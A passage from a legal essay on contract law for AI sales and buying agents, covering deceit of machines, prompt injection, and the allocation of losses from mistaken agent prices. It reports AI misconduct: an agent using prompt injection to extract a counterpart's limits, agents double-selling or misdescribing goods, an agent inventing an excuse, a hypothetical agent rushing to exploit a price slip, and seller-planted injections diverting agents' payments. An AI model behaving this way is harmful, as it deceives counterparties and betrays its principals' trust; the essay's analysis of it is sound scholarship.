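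The Fraud Act does not cover what happens to the contract, but the English High Court considered a civil claim for deceit in *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007). FleetPro had used a discount code reserved for members of a pilots' association to order cars for other people, and Renault's computer had processed the orders. The judge saw no objection in principle to holding that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine, provided the machine would have handled the order differently if it had been given the correct information.

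The rules on attribution support that conclusion. To enforce the sale, the buyer has to argue that the agent's acceptance was the shop's, so he cannot easily argue that a lie told to the agent was not told to the shop.

German law reached a similar result by a different route. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the German Criminal Code, requires that a human being was mistaken. In 1986 the legislature therefore added section 263a, on computer fraud. It punishes a person who seeks an unlawful gain and damages somebody's property by influencing the result of data processing in one of four ways:

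- setting up a program incorrectly
- using incorrect or incomplete data
- using data without authorisation
- influencing the processing in some other unauthorised way

The last two could cover almost any use of a computer that its owner dislikes. The German courts have mostly kept them narrow by asking whether the same conduct would have deceived a human clerk in the computer's place. On that approach, a forged letter from head office would count if a chatbot accepted it, but flattery would not, because a clerk who gives in to flattery has not been deceived.

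In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the High Court of Australia avoided the question of deception. Kennison had closed his bank account but kept his card, which he used to withdraw $200 from an offline cash machine. The machine could not check whether he still had an account, and the bank had programmed it to pay up to $200 when offline to anyone with a card and the right number. Kennison argued that the bank had therefore consented to the payment. The court upheld his conviction for larceny because a machine could not give the bank's consent and nobody with authority to consent had done so.

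Taken literally, that reasoning would make everyone who buys from a vending machine a thief, because a machine could never express its owner's consent. The decision makes more sense as one about the limits of the bank's permission. The bank had agreed to pay account holders, Kennison knew he was no longer one, and a gap in the programming did not extend that permission to him. A customer who lies to a chatbot about being a nurse is in much the same position, since the shop has agreed to give the discount only to nurses.

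*Kennison* is less useful to a seller whose customer merely persuaded the AI. The bank's condition was simple, and Kennison knew he did not meet it. But a shop that lets its AI agent negotiate has agreed to some discounts without specifying which, and the customer may honestly think that his is one of them.

### Planted instructions

Prompt injection is harder to treat as misrepresentation, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Bakke did not misstate any fact when he told the Chevrolet chatbot to call every reply binding.

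Some injected text makes a false claim by implication, such as a customer's message written to look as if it came from the shop's management or the company that runs the software. The Fraud Act covers implied representations, including those made by submitting something to a system. A bare command that the customer types in his own name implies much less, and a prosecutor would struggle to identify a false statement in it.

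The final category in section 263a seems to fit better, because influencing the processing does not require a statement. But it is difficult to say whether the conduct would have deceived the imaginary clerk, because no person would have gone along with it. A clerk would refuse if a customer told him to end every sentence with "and that's a legally binding offer".

A seller who only wants to escape the contract does not need to prove fraud. As with the $1 Tahoe, a customer cannot reasonably treat an acceptance he dictated as the seller's agreement, and in England or Singapore he would usually also have actual knowledge of the mistake. The seller does have to prove that the customer wrote the manipulative text, or knew what it would do, and that the agent accepted because of it. Article 8 of the Model Law, where a country enacts it, would give the seller another way to escape the contract.

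The customer's knowledge is hard to prove if he did not write the instruction. Suppose he uploads a specification he found online, and somebody else has hidden text in it that makes agents cut their prices. He has deceived nobody, so the seller would have to show that the customer noticed something odd about the price.

### The argument that whatever the system permits is allowed

Cryptocurrency traders use the slogan "code is law" for the view that anything a program allows its users to do is legitimate. Applied to a chatbot, this would mean that the only real rules are the ones the software enforces, so a shop that did not want to sell at 80% off should have built an agent that couldn't. Gamblers and traders have tested this argument in court, with mixed results.

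In *United States v. Kane*, federal prosecutors in Nevada charged John Kane and Andre Nestor, who had profited from a fault in a video-poker machine. A player who pressed ordinary buttons in a particular order could win a hand at a low stake and then make the machine pay for it again at a higher one. The charges were conspiracy to commit wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Kane's lawyer argued that the men had only pressed buttons they were entitled to press. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the hacking charge. The prosecutors dropped it in 2013 and later dropped the fraud charges too.

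A buyer who persuades a shop's chatbot by typing into a box open to customers is using the chatbot much as Kane used the poker machine. The case therefore suggests that hacking law is poorly suited to pursuing such a buyer. But no court decided whether the two men had committed fraud or could keep their winnings. A casino suing to recover its money could have relied on the machine's payout table, which did not entitle players to be paid twice for one hand.

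*Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017) poses a greater risk to a buyer who manipulates an AI. Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million playing a form of baccarat at a London casino in 2012. The patterns on the backs of the cards were slightly uneven. His companion, pretending to be superstitious, asked the croupier to turn certain cards round so that Ivey could recognise the valuable ones from behind. The casino refused to pay and he sued. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely believed this was legitimate play.

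The UK Supreme Court held that Ivey had cheated, so he could not recover the money. He had never touched the cards, but he had got the croupier to arrange them for him without her understanding what she was doing, and the court saw no difference between that and rearranging them himself. An AI agent that follows a customer's requests without recognising their purpose is in a similar position to the croupier. The comparison is limited, though, because Ivey had agreed to play a game, and both sides accepted that their contract included a promise not to cheat. A shopper who has not yet bought anything has made no such promise.

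The Supreme Court also changed the test for dishonesty, which a prosecutor must prove under the Fraud Act. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* describe the older two-stage test from *R v Ghosh*, which asked whether reasonable and honest people would consider the conduct dishonest, and whether the defendant realised that they would. In *Ivey* the court rejected the second stage, and the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2020 that the change applies in criminal cases. A court must still establish what the defendant knew and believed about the facts, but a customer who lies to a chatbot cannot defend himself by saying that everyone he knows online considers it acceptable.

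### Mango Markets and the missing lie

The best-known test of "code is law" concerned Mango Markets, a blockchain trading and lending platform. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO, the platform's token. He then used his inflated position as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency. He called this a legal trading strategy, but prosecutors said he never intended to repay the money.

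At Eisenberg's trial in 2024, his lawyer argued that the trades fully complied with the platform's code. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* reports that a lawyer at another firm thought Eisenberg "didn’t even lie to the machine". The jury nevertheless convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them, leaving the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute again, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). The wire fraud charge failed because there was no false statement. The government had argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg falsely implied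 that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. The judge found no evidence that pressing the button obliged him to repay, partly because the platform had no terms of service. The platform also measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

The ruling was only a partial victory for "code is law". The judge did not treat Mango's rules as relevant to the trades Eisenberg made on other platforms to move the price, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). A platform's design can shape what its users should expect of one another, but it does not authorize what they do elsewhere.

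Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal. In a brief of 22 December 2025, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argued that the word "borrow" itself implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide set out borrowers' obligations. They compared the platform to the software banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

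In November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke of the same federal court took a similar view of wire fraud when she acquitted the brothers James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, after a jury had failed to agree in 2025. They had used a software flaw to take $25 million in 12 seconds from traders on the Ethereum blockchain. Those traders ran bots that profit at the expense of ordinary users by trading just before and just after them. Clarke found that the brothers had told no lie, and left aside whether they had acted morally or broken some other law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

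The brothers did submit some false data, but Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that it had no effect on how the system responded. A seller could face the same objection if his customer's lie to the agent made no difference to the price.

Despite these acquittals, people who take money from a badly designed system can still be convicted. In October 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering involving more than $53 million from the crypto exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

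Eisenberg's acquittal is of little help to customers of an AI sales agent. He pressed a button whose meaning was in dispute, whereas customers write to the agent in ordinary sentences, and a sentence such as "your competitor quoted me £510" is either true or false. A chatbot is therefore much easier to lie to than a lending program. A customer who only pleads and argues is closer to Eisenberg, since he has told no lie, but that would protect him only from a fraud charge. A seller who relies on mistake does not have to prove fraud, and the civil standard of proof is lower.

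### Can the company be the weaker party?

A seller whose AI agent gave in without being lied to might argue that the bargain was unconscionable. In *Donovan*, the California case about the Jaguar, a harsh result was enough to show unconscionability once the dealer had made an honest mistake. In Australia, England and Singapore, unconscionability is a separate doctrine that lets a court set aside a contract because one party exploited the other's serious weakness. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) compares the three countries' versions.

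The Australian rule comes from *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), in which an elderly couple with limited English had guaranteed their son's business debts. The weaker party must have been under a special disadvantage that "seriously affects the ability of the innocent party to make a judgment" about his own interests. The stronger party must have known of the disadvantage and taken advantage of it. In a later case about a gambler and a casino, the High Court of Australia also required "a predatory state of mind", although it is uncertain whether this requirement has survived. English law requires a serious disadvantage, morally culpable exploitation, and a result that is overreaching and oppressive. Singapore's courts look for a physical, mental or emotional infirmity that the stronger party exploited. In Australia and Singapore, the stronger party can still keep the contract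 from being set aside by proving that it was fair, just and reasonable.

Cheong and Zou treat customers as the weaker party. One of their examples is an insurer that uses machine learning to price travel policies in ways customers cannot understand or challenge. They propose that courts consider whether the insurer should have known that its system would leave a whole class of customers unable to protect themselves, even if it knew nothing about any particular customer.

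A shop owner could respond that he had only a program to protect his interests while he slept, and that the customer knew flattery worked on it. If the program is merely the owner's tool, its susceptibility to flattery is arguably his own weakness. A customer who set out to exploit that weakness also seems to have the predatory state of mind that the Australian court described.

A company would struggle to show the kind of disadvantage the doctrine requires. Judges developed the doctrine for people whose age, illness, ignorance or dependence kept them from protecting their own interests, and a difference in bargaining power is not enough. A company has no emotions, and it can read its agent's logs, cap the discounts the agent offers or switch it off. Cheong and Zou acknowledge that businesses often use other companies' models without fully understanding them, but stress that these businesses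 choose to deploy the models and stand to benefit. A sole trader who bought a chatbot on a vendor's assurances would attract more sympathy than a supermarket chain, though probably not enough to win.

In most cases the seller would not need the doctrine, because a predatory buyer usually knows that the price is a mistake. It would be more useful if a court treated the seller's mistake as one about his agent rather than about a term of the contract. It might also help if the buyer realised only after the sale that the price was a mistake. In *Amadio* one judge spoke of a party "attempting to enforce, or retain the benefit of" a dealing, and two senior Australian judges have since suggested that keeping a benefit can be unconscionable even when getting it was not. Some scholars object that the doctrine protects a weaker party's consent, which he gives when the contract is made.

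Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law may be more promising. It forbids unconscionable conduct in trade or commerce, and it covers acquiring goods as well as supplying them. The section does not mention special disadvantage, and it can apply to a "system of conduct" even if nobody identifies an individual victim. In *Productivity Partners* (2024) the High Court of Australia applied it to a college that had removed two checks on enrolments, knowing that unsuitable students would run up debts as a result. One of the judges inferred the college's intention from the system it had adopted.

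Cheong and Zou would use this approach against companies that remove safeguards from their contracting software. The wording could also cover a reseller who regularly manipulates shops' chatbots into selling stock at a fraction of its value. It would not normally cover a family buying one sofa, because they are not acting in trade or commerce.

### The buyer's best case

A buyer who has told no lies and planted no instructions has a strong argument for keeping the bargain. Hard bargaining is lawful, and the seller chose who would negotiate for him. If a furniture shop hires a soft-hearted salesman, it has to honour the discounts he gives within his authority, even to customers who ask for him because of his reputation. The shop could have hired somebody tougher. Similarly, a shop that uses an AI agent could have put a minimum price in the code, and it also saves a salary and gets a negotiator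 that works all night.

Some customers pay an AI agent more than it would have accepted, because they don't think to haggle or they give up too soon, and sellers don't refund the difference. Under the opposite rule, sellers could keep these sales but cancel the ones in which the customer negotiated better, so customers would bear the agent's errors in both directions. Hinojosa argues that letting businesses disown what their chatbots promise would also turn automation into a "liability shield" and encourage them to deploy poor systems.

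Customers also need to know which bargaining tactics are allowed. They can tell when they are lying, but a rule against persuading a chatbot too well would leave honest hagglers guessing how much patience or charm is too much, particularly when the seller's software will continue the conversation indefinitely.

The argument does not help a customer who lied, since an employer can be a victim of deceit even if the clerk was gullible. Nor does it help one who knows that the price is an error, because the shop's choice of negotiator doesn't change what he knows. The difficult cases involve a customer who realises that the agent's offer is too generous but thinks the agent is allowed to make it. If he talks a £600 desk down to £420, he may well suspect that the owner would have held out for more, but he can keep the desk because he knows only that the owner is getting a poor bargain. If the agent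 then drops to £60, he can keep it only if he persuades a court that he thought the owner had left even that decision to the software.

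## What changes when the buyer is an AI agent too?

A person who negotiates the price of a desk from £600 down to £60 has read the whole conversation, so a court can ask what he understood from it. If an AI agent negotiates for him, he may see only the receipt. A seller who wants to undo the sale then has to prove what the buyer knew, and the buyer can truthfully say that he didn't follow the negotiation.

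Few shoppers buy through AI agents yet. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. Large companies have gone further. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026).

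### How agents bargain with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled on Slack, and nobody approved their deals. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then handed over the goods. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

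Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The employees didn't notice the difference, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Owners who can't tell when their agent has overpaid may also fail to notice a suspiciously low price.

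Small differences like these add up. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), seven models acted as merchants through a series of purchases, and the most successful finished with about 21 times as much cash as the least successful.

In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. Instructions mattered more in a competition run by researchers at MIT and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Friendly agents reached agreement more often, but assertive ones got more from the deals they made.

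The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that made the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the other agent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the injecting agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It did not win overall because the other agents rated it among the worst to deal with. Its author worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation for large corporations, so the technique may also be used outside competitions.

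Agents also break promises without being told to cheat. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each. After 30 simulated days, they switched 20 of the agents to a different model for another week, testing five models this way. Under ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In 15.4% of their agreed deals, sellers completed the sale even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than they had stated. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4%.

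### A price that nobody saw

UETA has recognised contracts between two electronic agents since 1999, so Anthropic's conclusion that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is too pessimistic about whether such deals can be contracts. The law is much less clear about how to treat an AI agent's knowledge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) predicts that courts will instinctively turn to agency law, but warns that the doctrine they will need still has to be developed.

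Suppose an office manager tells her buying agent to get 40 desks for no more than £550 each. Overnight it haggles with a manufacturer's AI sales agent, which comes down from £600 to £540. The buying agent keeps proposing further discounts, for quantity, early payment and collection, until the sales agent miscalculates and offers the desks at £54 each. The buying agent writes in its working notes that £54 is probably a slip for £540 and that it should order before anyone corrects it. It pays £2,160 for desks that should have cost £21,600. The buying agent has told no lies, and the manager finds the receipt the next morning.

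In Germany the manufacturer could probably avoid the sale anyway. In England a court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts as the buyer's.

If only the manager's own knowledge counts, she keeps the desks. She was asleep when the agent placed the order, and a reasonable person in her place would not have known about it either. This rule rewards owners for not monitoring their agents, so a sensible buyer would tell her agent to report nothing until it had paid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of AI agents that would record who set each agent's scope and who approved each decision it referred to a human. Those records would expose a manager who had approved the £54 herself, but if her agent never referred anything to her, there would be no approval on record.

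The rule would also favour buyers who use AI agents over those who don't. Under it, the Singapore printer buyer who lost his case because of what his brother knew would have won if he had sent an AI agent.

A court could look at the developer's knowledge instead, as the programmer test in *Quoine* suggests. That test was easier to apply in *Quoine*, where a director of the company had written the software. Here one company trained the model, another turned it into a buying agent, and the manager added one sentence about desks. None of them had planned to profit from a misplaced decimal point, so the manager would probably keep the desks again.

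The developer's knowledge would matter if the developer had designed the agent to look for sellers' errors. The manager could then lose her bargain because of a plan she didn't know about. The MIT competitor who wrote the prompt injection would rightly fail this test too. But nobody told the models in Wang and colleagues' market to promise the same goods twice. A developer who never checks for such behaviour is less likely to foresee it, so this test gives developers a reason not to check.

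The manager loses if the court relies on the agent's own records, which show that the agent had recognised the mistake. *Acting with AI* (2026), which is about torts and not contracts, would make the full log of an agent's work, including its intermediate reasoning, the main evidence.

A court reading such a log would need to distinguish an agent that merely noticed a possible pricing error from one that contemplated or planned exploiting it. A careful agent might write "possible error?" beside every low price and then ask the seller about it. Wang and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they had AI judges look for misconduct in agents' recorded reasoning. They counted misconduct as "considered" only if the agent contemplated or planned it, not if it merely recognised a risk.

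This approach favours buyers whose agents reason less. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from the agents of restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. An agent like that might have bought the desks at £54 without writing anything about the price, and its owner would keep them. An agent that compared prices would notice the mistake, and its owner would lose the bargain as a result.

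A better solution is to ask what a reasonable buyer would have realised on reading the agents' conversation, which is close to Lord Mance's test in *Quoine*. Anyone who saw the price fall from £540 to £54 in one message would have suspected an error. The manager would gain nothing by staying ignorant or by choosing an agent that kept no notes. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Ayres and Balkin's argument that the law can apply objective standards to agents that have no intentions. Even an owner who did nothing wrong loses only a windfall, because she gets her £2,160 back.

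If the buying agent had invented a cheaper quote from a competitor to get its discount, none of this would matter, because the manufacturer could set the sale aside for misrepresentation even if nobody had meant to deceive it. Agents do make things up unprompted. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog blamed its slow reply on being busy moving house.

### When the seller manipulates the buyer's agent

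Sellers can also manipulate buyers' agents. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses in their market fill their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to the customer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the business that used it.

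Newer agents still differ widely. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips, but Claude Opus never did. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents failed nearly half the time in Visa's test, which covered tasks such as buying a television.

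A dishonest seller is an easier legal case than the sleeping office manager, because somebody wrote the seller's page and knew what it said. If a restaurant claims an award it never won, and an agent books a table because of it, the customer can rely on misrepresentation. If the page contains a hidden instruction to buy, the seller knows that the order doesn't show what the customer wants, which puts him in much the same position as Bakke, who dictated the Chevrolet chatbot's acceptance. The customer may still have trouble proving it and would need her agent's log, because the instruction may be invisible to people looking at the page and the seller can delete it afterwards.

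A page that contains no lies or hidden commands is harder to challenge. The MIT Media Lab found that product order, prices, ratings and short persuasive messages swayed AI agents far more than they swayed people, and the messages worked even when the products were otherwise identical. A shop could test fifty layouts on popular shopping agents and keep the one that sells most. The resulting contract would probably stand, because if a customer may flatter a shop's chatbot, it seems the shop may also appeal to the weaknesses of the customer's agent. Consumer protection law may give a private shopper more help.

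A customer might also argue that her agent had no permission to make the purchase. In an example from *Acting with AI*, a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking slots at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship payment. *Acting with AI* argues that such a general request should not authorise so large a commitment, and asks whether the user had a real chance to check it first. In a contract dispute, the organisers would reply that the agent was just the user's tool. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Perplexity's favour gives them some support by analogy, because it treated the shopper as the one acting through an AI assistant.

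### Agreeing on the rules in advance

Businesses whose agents will trade repeatedly can decide in advance which unexpected outcomes will bind them. The draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are meant for a framework contract between two businesses or the rules of a trading platform. The European Law Institute had not approved the version of 28 May 2026.

Under the first term, each party must set up its system to match the contract's limits, and guarantees that it has done so. The second requires the parties to use only systems that the contract allows. If a party uses another system, the draft offers three possible consequences: its deals fall outside the terms, it is in breach of contract, or it bears the effects of what the system does and compensates the other side for any losses. The third term stops the parties from challenging a deal solely because no human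 supervised it, but they can still plead mistake.

The fourth term deals with attribution. Each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does, with an exception for unexpected outcomes that comes in four versions:

- **Option A:** an unexpected outcome does not bind the party whose system produced it.
- **Option B:** that party can object promptly if it could not reasonably have expected the outcome, and the two sides then review it and may agree to drop it.
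- **Option C:** the outcome does not bind that party, which must promptly give notice that it rejects the deal, but it can also promptly choose to accept it.
- **Option D:** that party escapes the deal only if it promptly gives notice, and otherwise the deal stands.

None of these options depends on what the other side knew, so they favour the party with the faulty system more than article 8 of the Model Law does, and nobody has to decide whose knowledge counts. If the desk manufacturer's contract contained option D and a suitable definition, the manufacturer could cancel the sale at nine in the morning without proving anything about the manager or her agent. Option B would help it much less, because the manager would have to agree to give up a £19,440 saving. Option C could let the manufacturer keep the unusual deals it likes and reject the others, as long as it decides quickly.

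The draft also offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome. The first covers anything outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. If the contract allows desk prices between £450 and £650, a price of £54 is unexpected. The second covers actions the parties could not reasonably have expected, which would lead to arguments about how often the manufacturer's agent makes concessions. The third covers departures from the parameters or objectives the user has set. If the manufacturer had privately set a minimum of £500, it might be able to cancel a sale at £480 that the manager had no reason to doubt. The first definition seems the safest, because both sides can check the outcome against the contract.

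Terms like these don't help parties who have never dealt with each other, unless they meet on a platform that imposes the terms. They also bind only the parties, so if the manager had already resold the desks to another company, the terms would not decide whether that company could keep the desks. The draft does not cover consumers either, on the view that it would need changes to fit the rules on unfair terms.

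The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, introduced its Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. Arbitration can be quicker than court, but it generally binds only those who agreed to it. If the agents accepted the arbitration clause, the parties might first argue about whether the agents had authority to do so. An arbitrator would still need a rule about whose knowledge of the mistake counts.

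Payment mandates are a more technical approach. Google developed its Agent Payment Protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Bansal and colleagues explain that it handles agents' payments through cryptographically signed "Mandates". The signature lets others check who approved a mandate and whether anybody has altered it since. The office manager's mandate might permit her agent to buy 40 desks for up to £550 each. If text on a seller's page persuaded the agent to pay £900 a desk, the mandate would be good evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority.

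A mandate could also show who the agent was buying for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that when a human agent does not disclose this, the seller can hold the agent to the contract as well as the principal. That option does not help a seller when the agent is software.

But a mandate with only a maximum price would not help the desk manufacturer, because £54 is well below £550. Such a mandate records what the buyer was willing to pay, but does not show what the seller was willing to accept or what either side knew. A signed minimum price from the seller would be more useful. If the buying agent could check it before paying, it would know that the selling agent had no authority to sell at £54, though the seller would have to reveal the lowest price it would take.

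## Who should bear the loss, and can terms of sale decide it in advance?

Companies that trade with each other regularly can agree in advance what happens when an agent goes wrong, but a shop's customers usually just click "buy" without negotiating terms. If the shop's AI sales agent sells a £600 desk for £60, a court may have to decide whether the shop loses £540 or the customer loses the bargain.

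### Why the seller should pay

The seller profits from the agent and, as Hinojosa points out, is best placed to prevent the harm. A contract rule that excused every surprising price could also reward neglect, because the shops that tested their agents least would be surprised most often. Kolt found a similar problem in agency law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. A principal's liability for an AI agent's torts depends on how much control the principal exercises, so a company could avoid liability by not controlling its agent. Kolt would divide liability among those who design, deploy and use the agent, according to their ability to prevent the harm and their resources to remedy it.

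Sometimes the AI vendor can prevent a bad price more cheaply than the shop, since it can build a minimum-price feature once for all its customers. *Acting with AI* suggests that a developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable in tort if an agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The customer's contract is still with the shop, but the shop can ask its vendor to promise compensation.

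A small shop may not have the bargaining power to get one. Garvin argues in *Small Business and the False Dichotomies of Contract Law* that small businesses behave more like consumers than like large firms. They have less money, gather information less well and make more errors of judgment, yet the law treats them as powerful when they deal with consumers. This makes it harder to blame the owner of the British shop, though he was the only person who could have switched his chatbot off.

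### Why the seller should be released

A buyer who knows that a price is an error is hoping that nobody notices before the desk arrives, not relying on a promise. If he gets his £60 back, he is no worse off than before.

Enforcing such sales would also reward people for finding weaknesses. If certain wording reliably got customers a £600 desk for £60, a customer could sensibly spend a whole day looking for it, and the shop would have to spend money on stopping him, though neither effort would produce any more desks. *When it's too good to be true* (2020), a set of studies of price mistakes, found that consumers are more likely to take advantage of a mistake when they feel powerful and when they see the company as powerful. Large retailers can therefore expect more customers to exploit their mistakes than corner shops can.

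### What prevention costs

One way to choose between the two sides is to ask who could have avoided the loss most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed this for accidents in 1970. A common version of the test says that somebody should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss and *L* is its size. If the precaution prevents only some of the losses, *B* must be less than the part it prevents.

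Suppose a small furniture shop's agent has 5,000 conversations a year. In one conversation out of 1,000, it sells something below the shop's minimum price, and the shop loses an average of £400 on each of these sales. The expected loss is 40p per conversation, or £2,000 a year.

The owner could set a minimum price for each item in the checkout software, outside the language model. Suppose this costs £500 a year and prevents nine-tenths of the losses. The rest remain because the agent can still give away store credit or free delivery. The owner could also require an employee to approve every discount above 20%. If there are 300 such requests a year and each takes £2 of staff time, approval costs £600. If 20 customers give up waiting, and each would have brought in £30 of profit, the shop loses another £600.

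| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum price in the checkout | £500 | £1,800 |
| Human approval alone | £1,200 | £1,800 |
| Human approval added to the minimum price | £1,200 | At most £200 |

Either precaution is worthwhile alone, but the minimum price is much better value, and once the shop has one, adding approval costs more than it saves. A company selling £20,000 kitchens might reasonably want both, because with an average loss of £8,000, the minimum price would still leave it exposed to £4,000 of losses a year.

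The software must also check the limit at the moment of sale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it overspends. The paper recommends that the agent ask for confirmation before it commits, and says the marketplace could add a cooling-off period.

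Choosing a better model is also a precaution. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* analysed 2,136 agreements and found that the weakest group of models made irrational deals 19.2% of the time, while the strongest group made none. One selling agent offered 45 units for $900 when they had cost $1,350 to make, and told the buyer that this covered its costs. But agents that bargain sensibly with other agents may still give in to a person who shows them forged board minutes, so a shop with a good model still needs a minimum price.

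These figures suggest that the shop should bear the loss, since it can prevent £1,800 of losses for £500. But the customer can sometimes prevent a loss with very little effort. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a woman attending a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent left a note about the Texas conference with the booking, the hotel could clear up the mistake with one email. Similarly, a customer who sees a £600 desk for £60 can ask an employee about it. He only has to do this when a price looks wrong, whereas the shop has to guard against errors in all 5,000 conversations. He is therefore the cheapest avoider of obvious errors, but if the shop's agent sells the desk for £480 when the minimum is £500, only the shop can know that the price is a mistake.

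### A loss to one side and a gain to the other

The calculation has another weakness. When a car hits a wall, the damage makes society poorer, but when a shop sells a desk too cheaply, the customer gains what the shop loses. Gilboa and Kaplan (2022), in *The Costs of Mistakes*, base their theory of mistaken payments on this difference. They argue that the law should reverse a mistake that does no harm beyond moving money from one person to another, because otherwise people will spend too much on preventing something they could cheaply correct afterwards.

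The recipient may have relied on the mistake, however. In one of their examples, a bank sends $2,000 to the wrong person, Emma. She thinks it is a present from her aunt and buys a laptop that she can resell for only $1,500. The bank makes this kind of mistake in one transfer out of 100. It can halve the risk for $1 per transfer or eliminate it for $6. The total cost per transfer, counting both precautions and harm, depends on the rule:

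- **Emma keeps everything.** The bank would lose $20 per transfer on average, so it spends $6 to eliminate mistakes. The total is $6.
- **Emma repays everything.** The bank spends nothing, and Emma has a one in 100 chance of losing $500. The total is $5.
- **Emma repays $1,500.** The bank now bears the $500 loss, so it spends $1 to halve the risk. The remaining risk costs $2.50, and the total is $3.50.

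The third rule resembles German law. On this reasoning, a shop should be able to cancel the £60 sale if it covers an unsuspecting customer's wasted expenses. Emma's case is an imperfect comparison because she had no contract with the bank, whereas a customer who bargained honestly has some claim to the deal itself. Once the desk is in the customer's flat, undoing the sale also costs more than reversing a bank transfer.

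Rasmusen and Ayres (1993), in *Mutual And Unilateral Mistake in Contract Law*, consider how a seller's right to undo a mistaken sale affects whether buyers point out the mistake. They use the real case of Rose 2nd of Aberlone, a cow that a breeder sold cheaply because he thought she was barren. A buyer who notices such a mistake keeps quiet and profits if the seller can never undo the sale, but gains nothing by silence if the seller can, and so might as well speak up.

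Undoing sales has a cost, and some mistaken sales put the goods in the hands of the person who values them most. In that case Rasmusen and Ayres would let the sale stand. If the goods are worth more to the seller than to the buyer, they would allow the seller to cancel when

|*b*| > *g* × *L*

Here *b* is the value lost when the goods go to the wrong person, *g* is the probability that the buyer has not noticed the mistake, and *L* is now the cost of undoing the sale. Suppose *b* is £100 and *L* is £150. If half of buyers notice, the expected cost of cancelling is £75, so the seller should have the right to cancel. If no buyer notices, the expected cost is £150 and the sale should stand.

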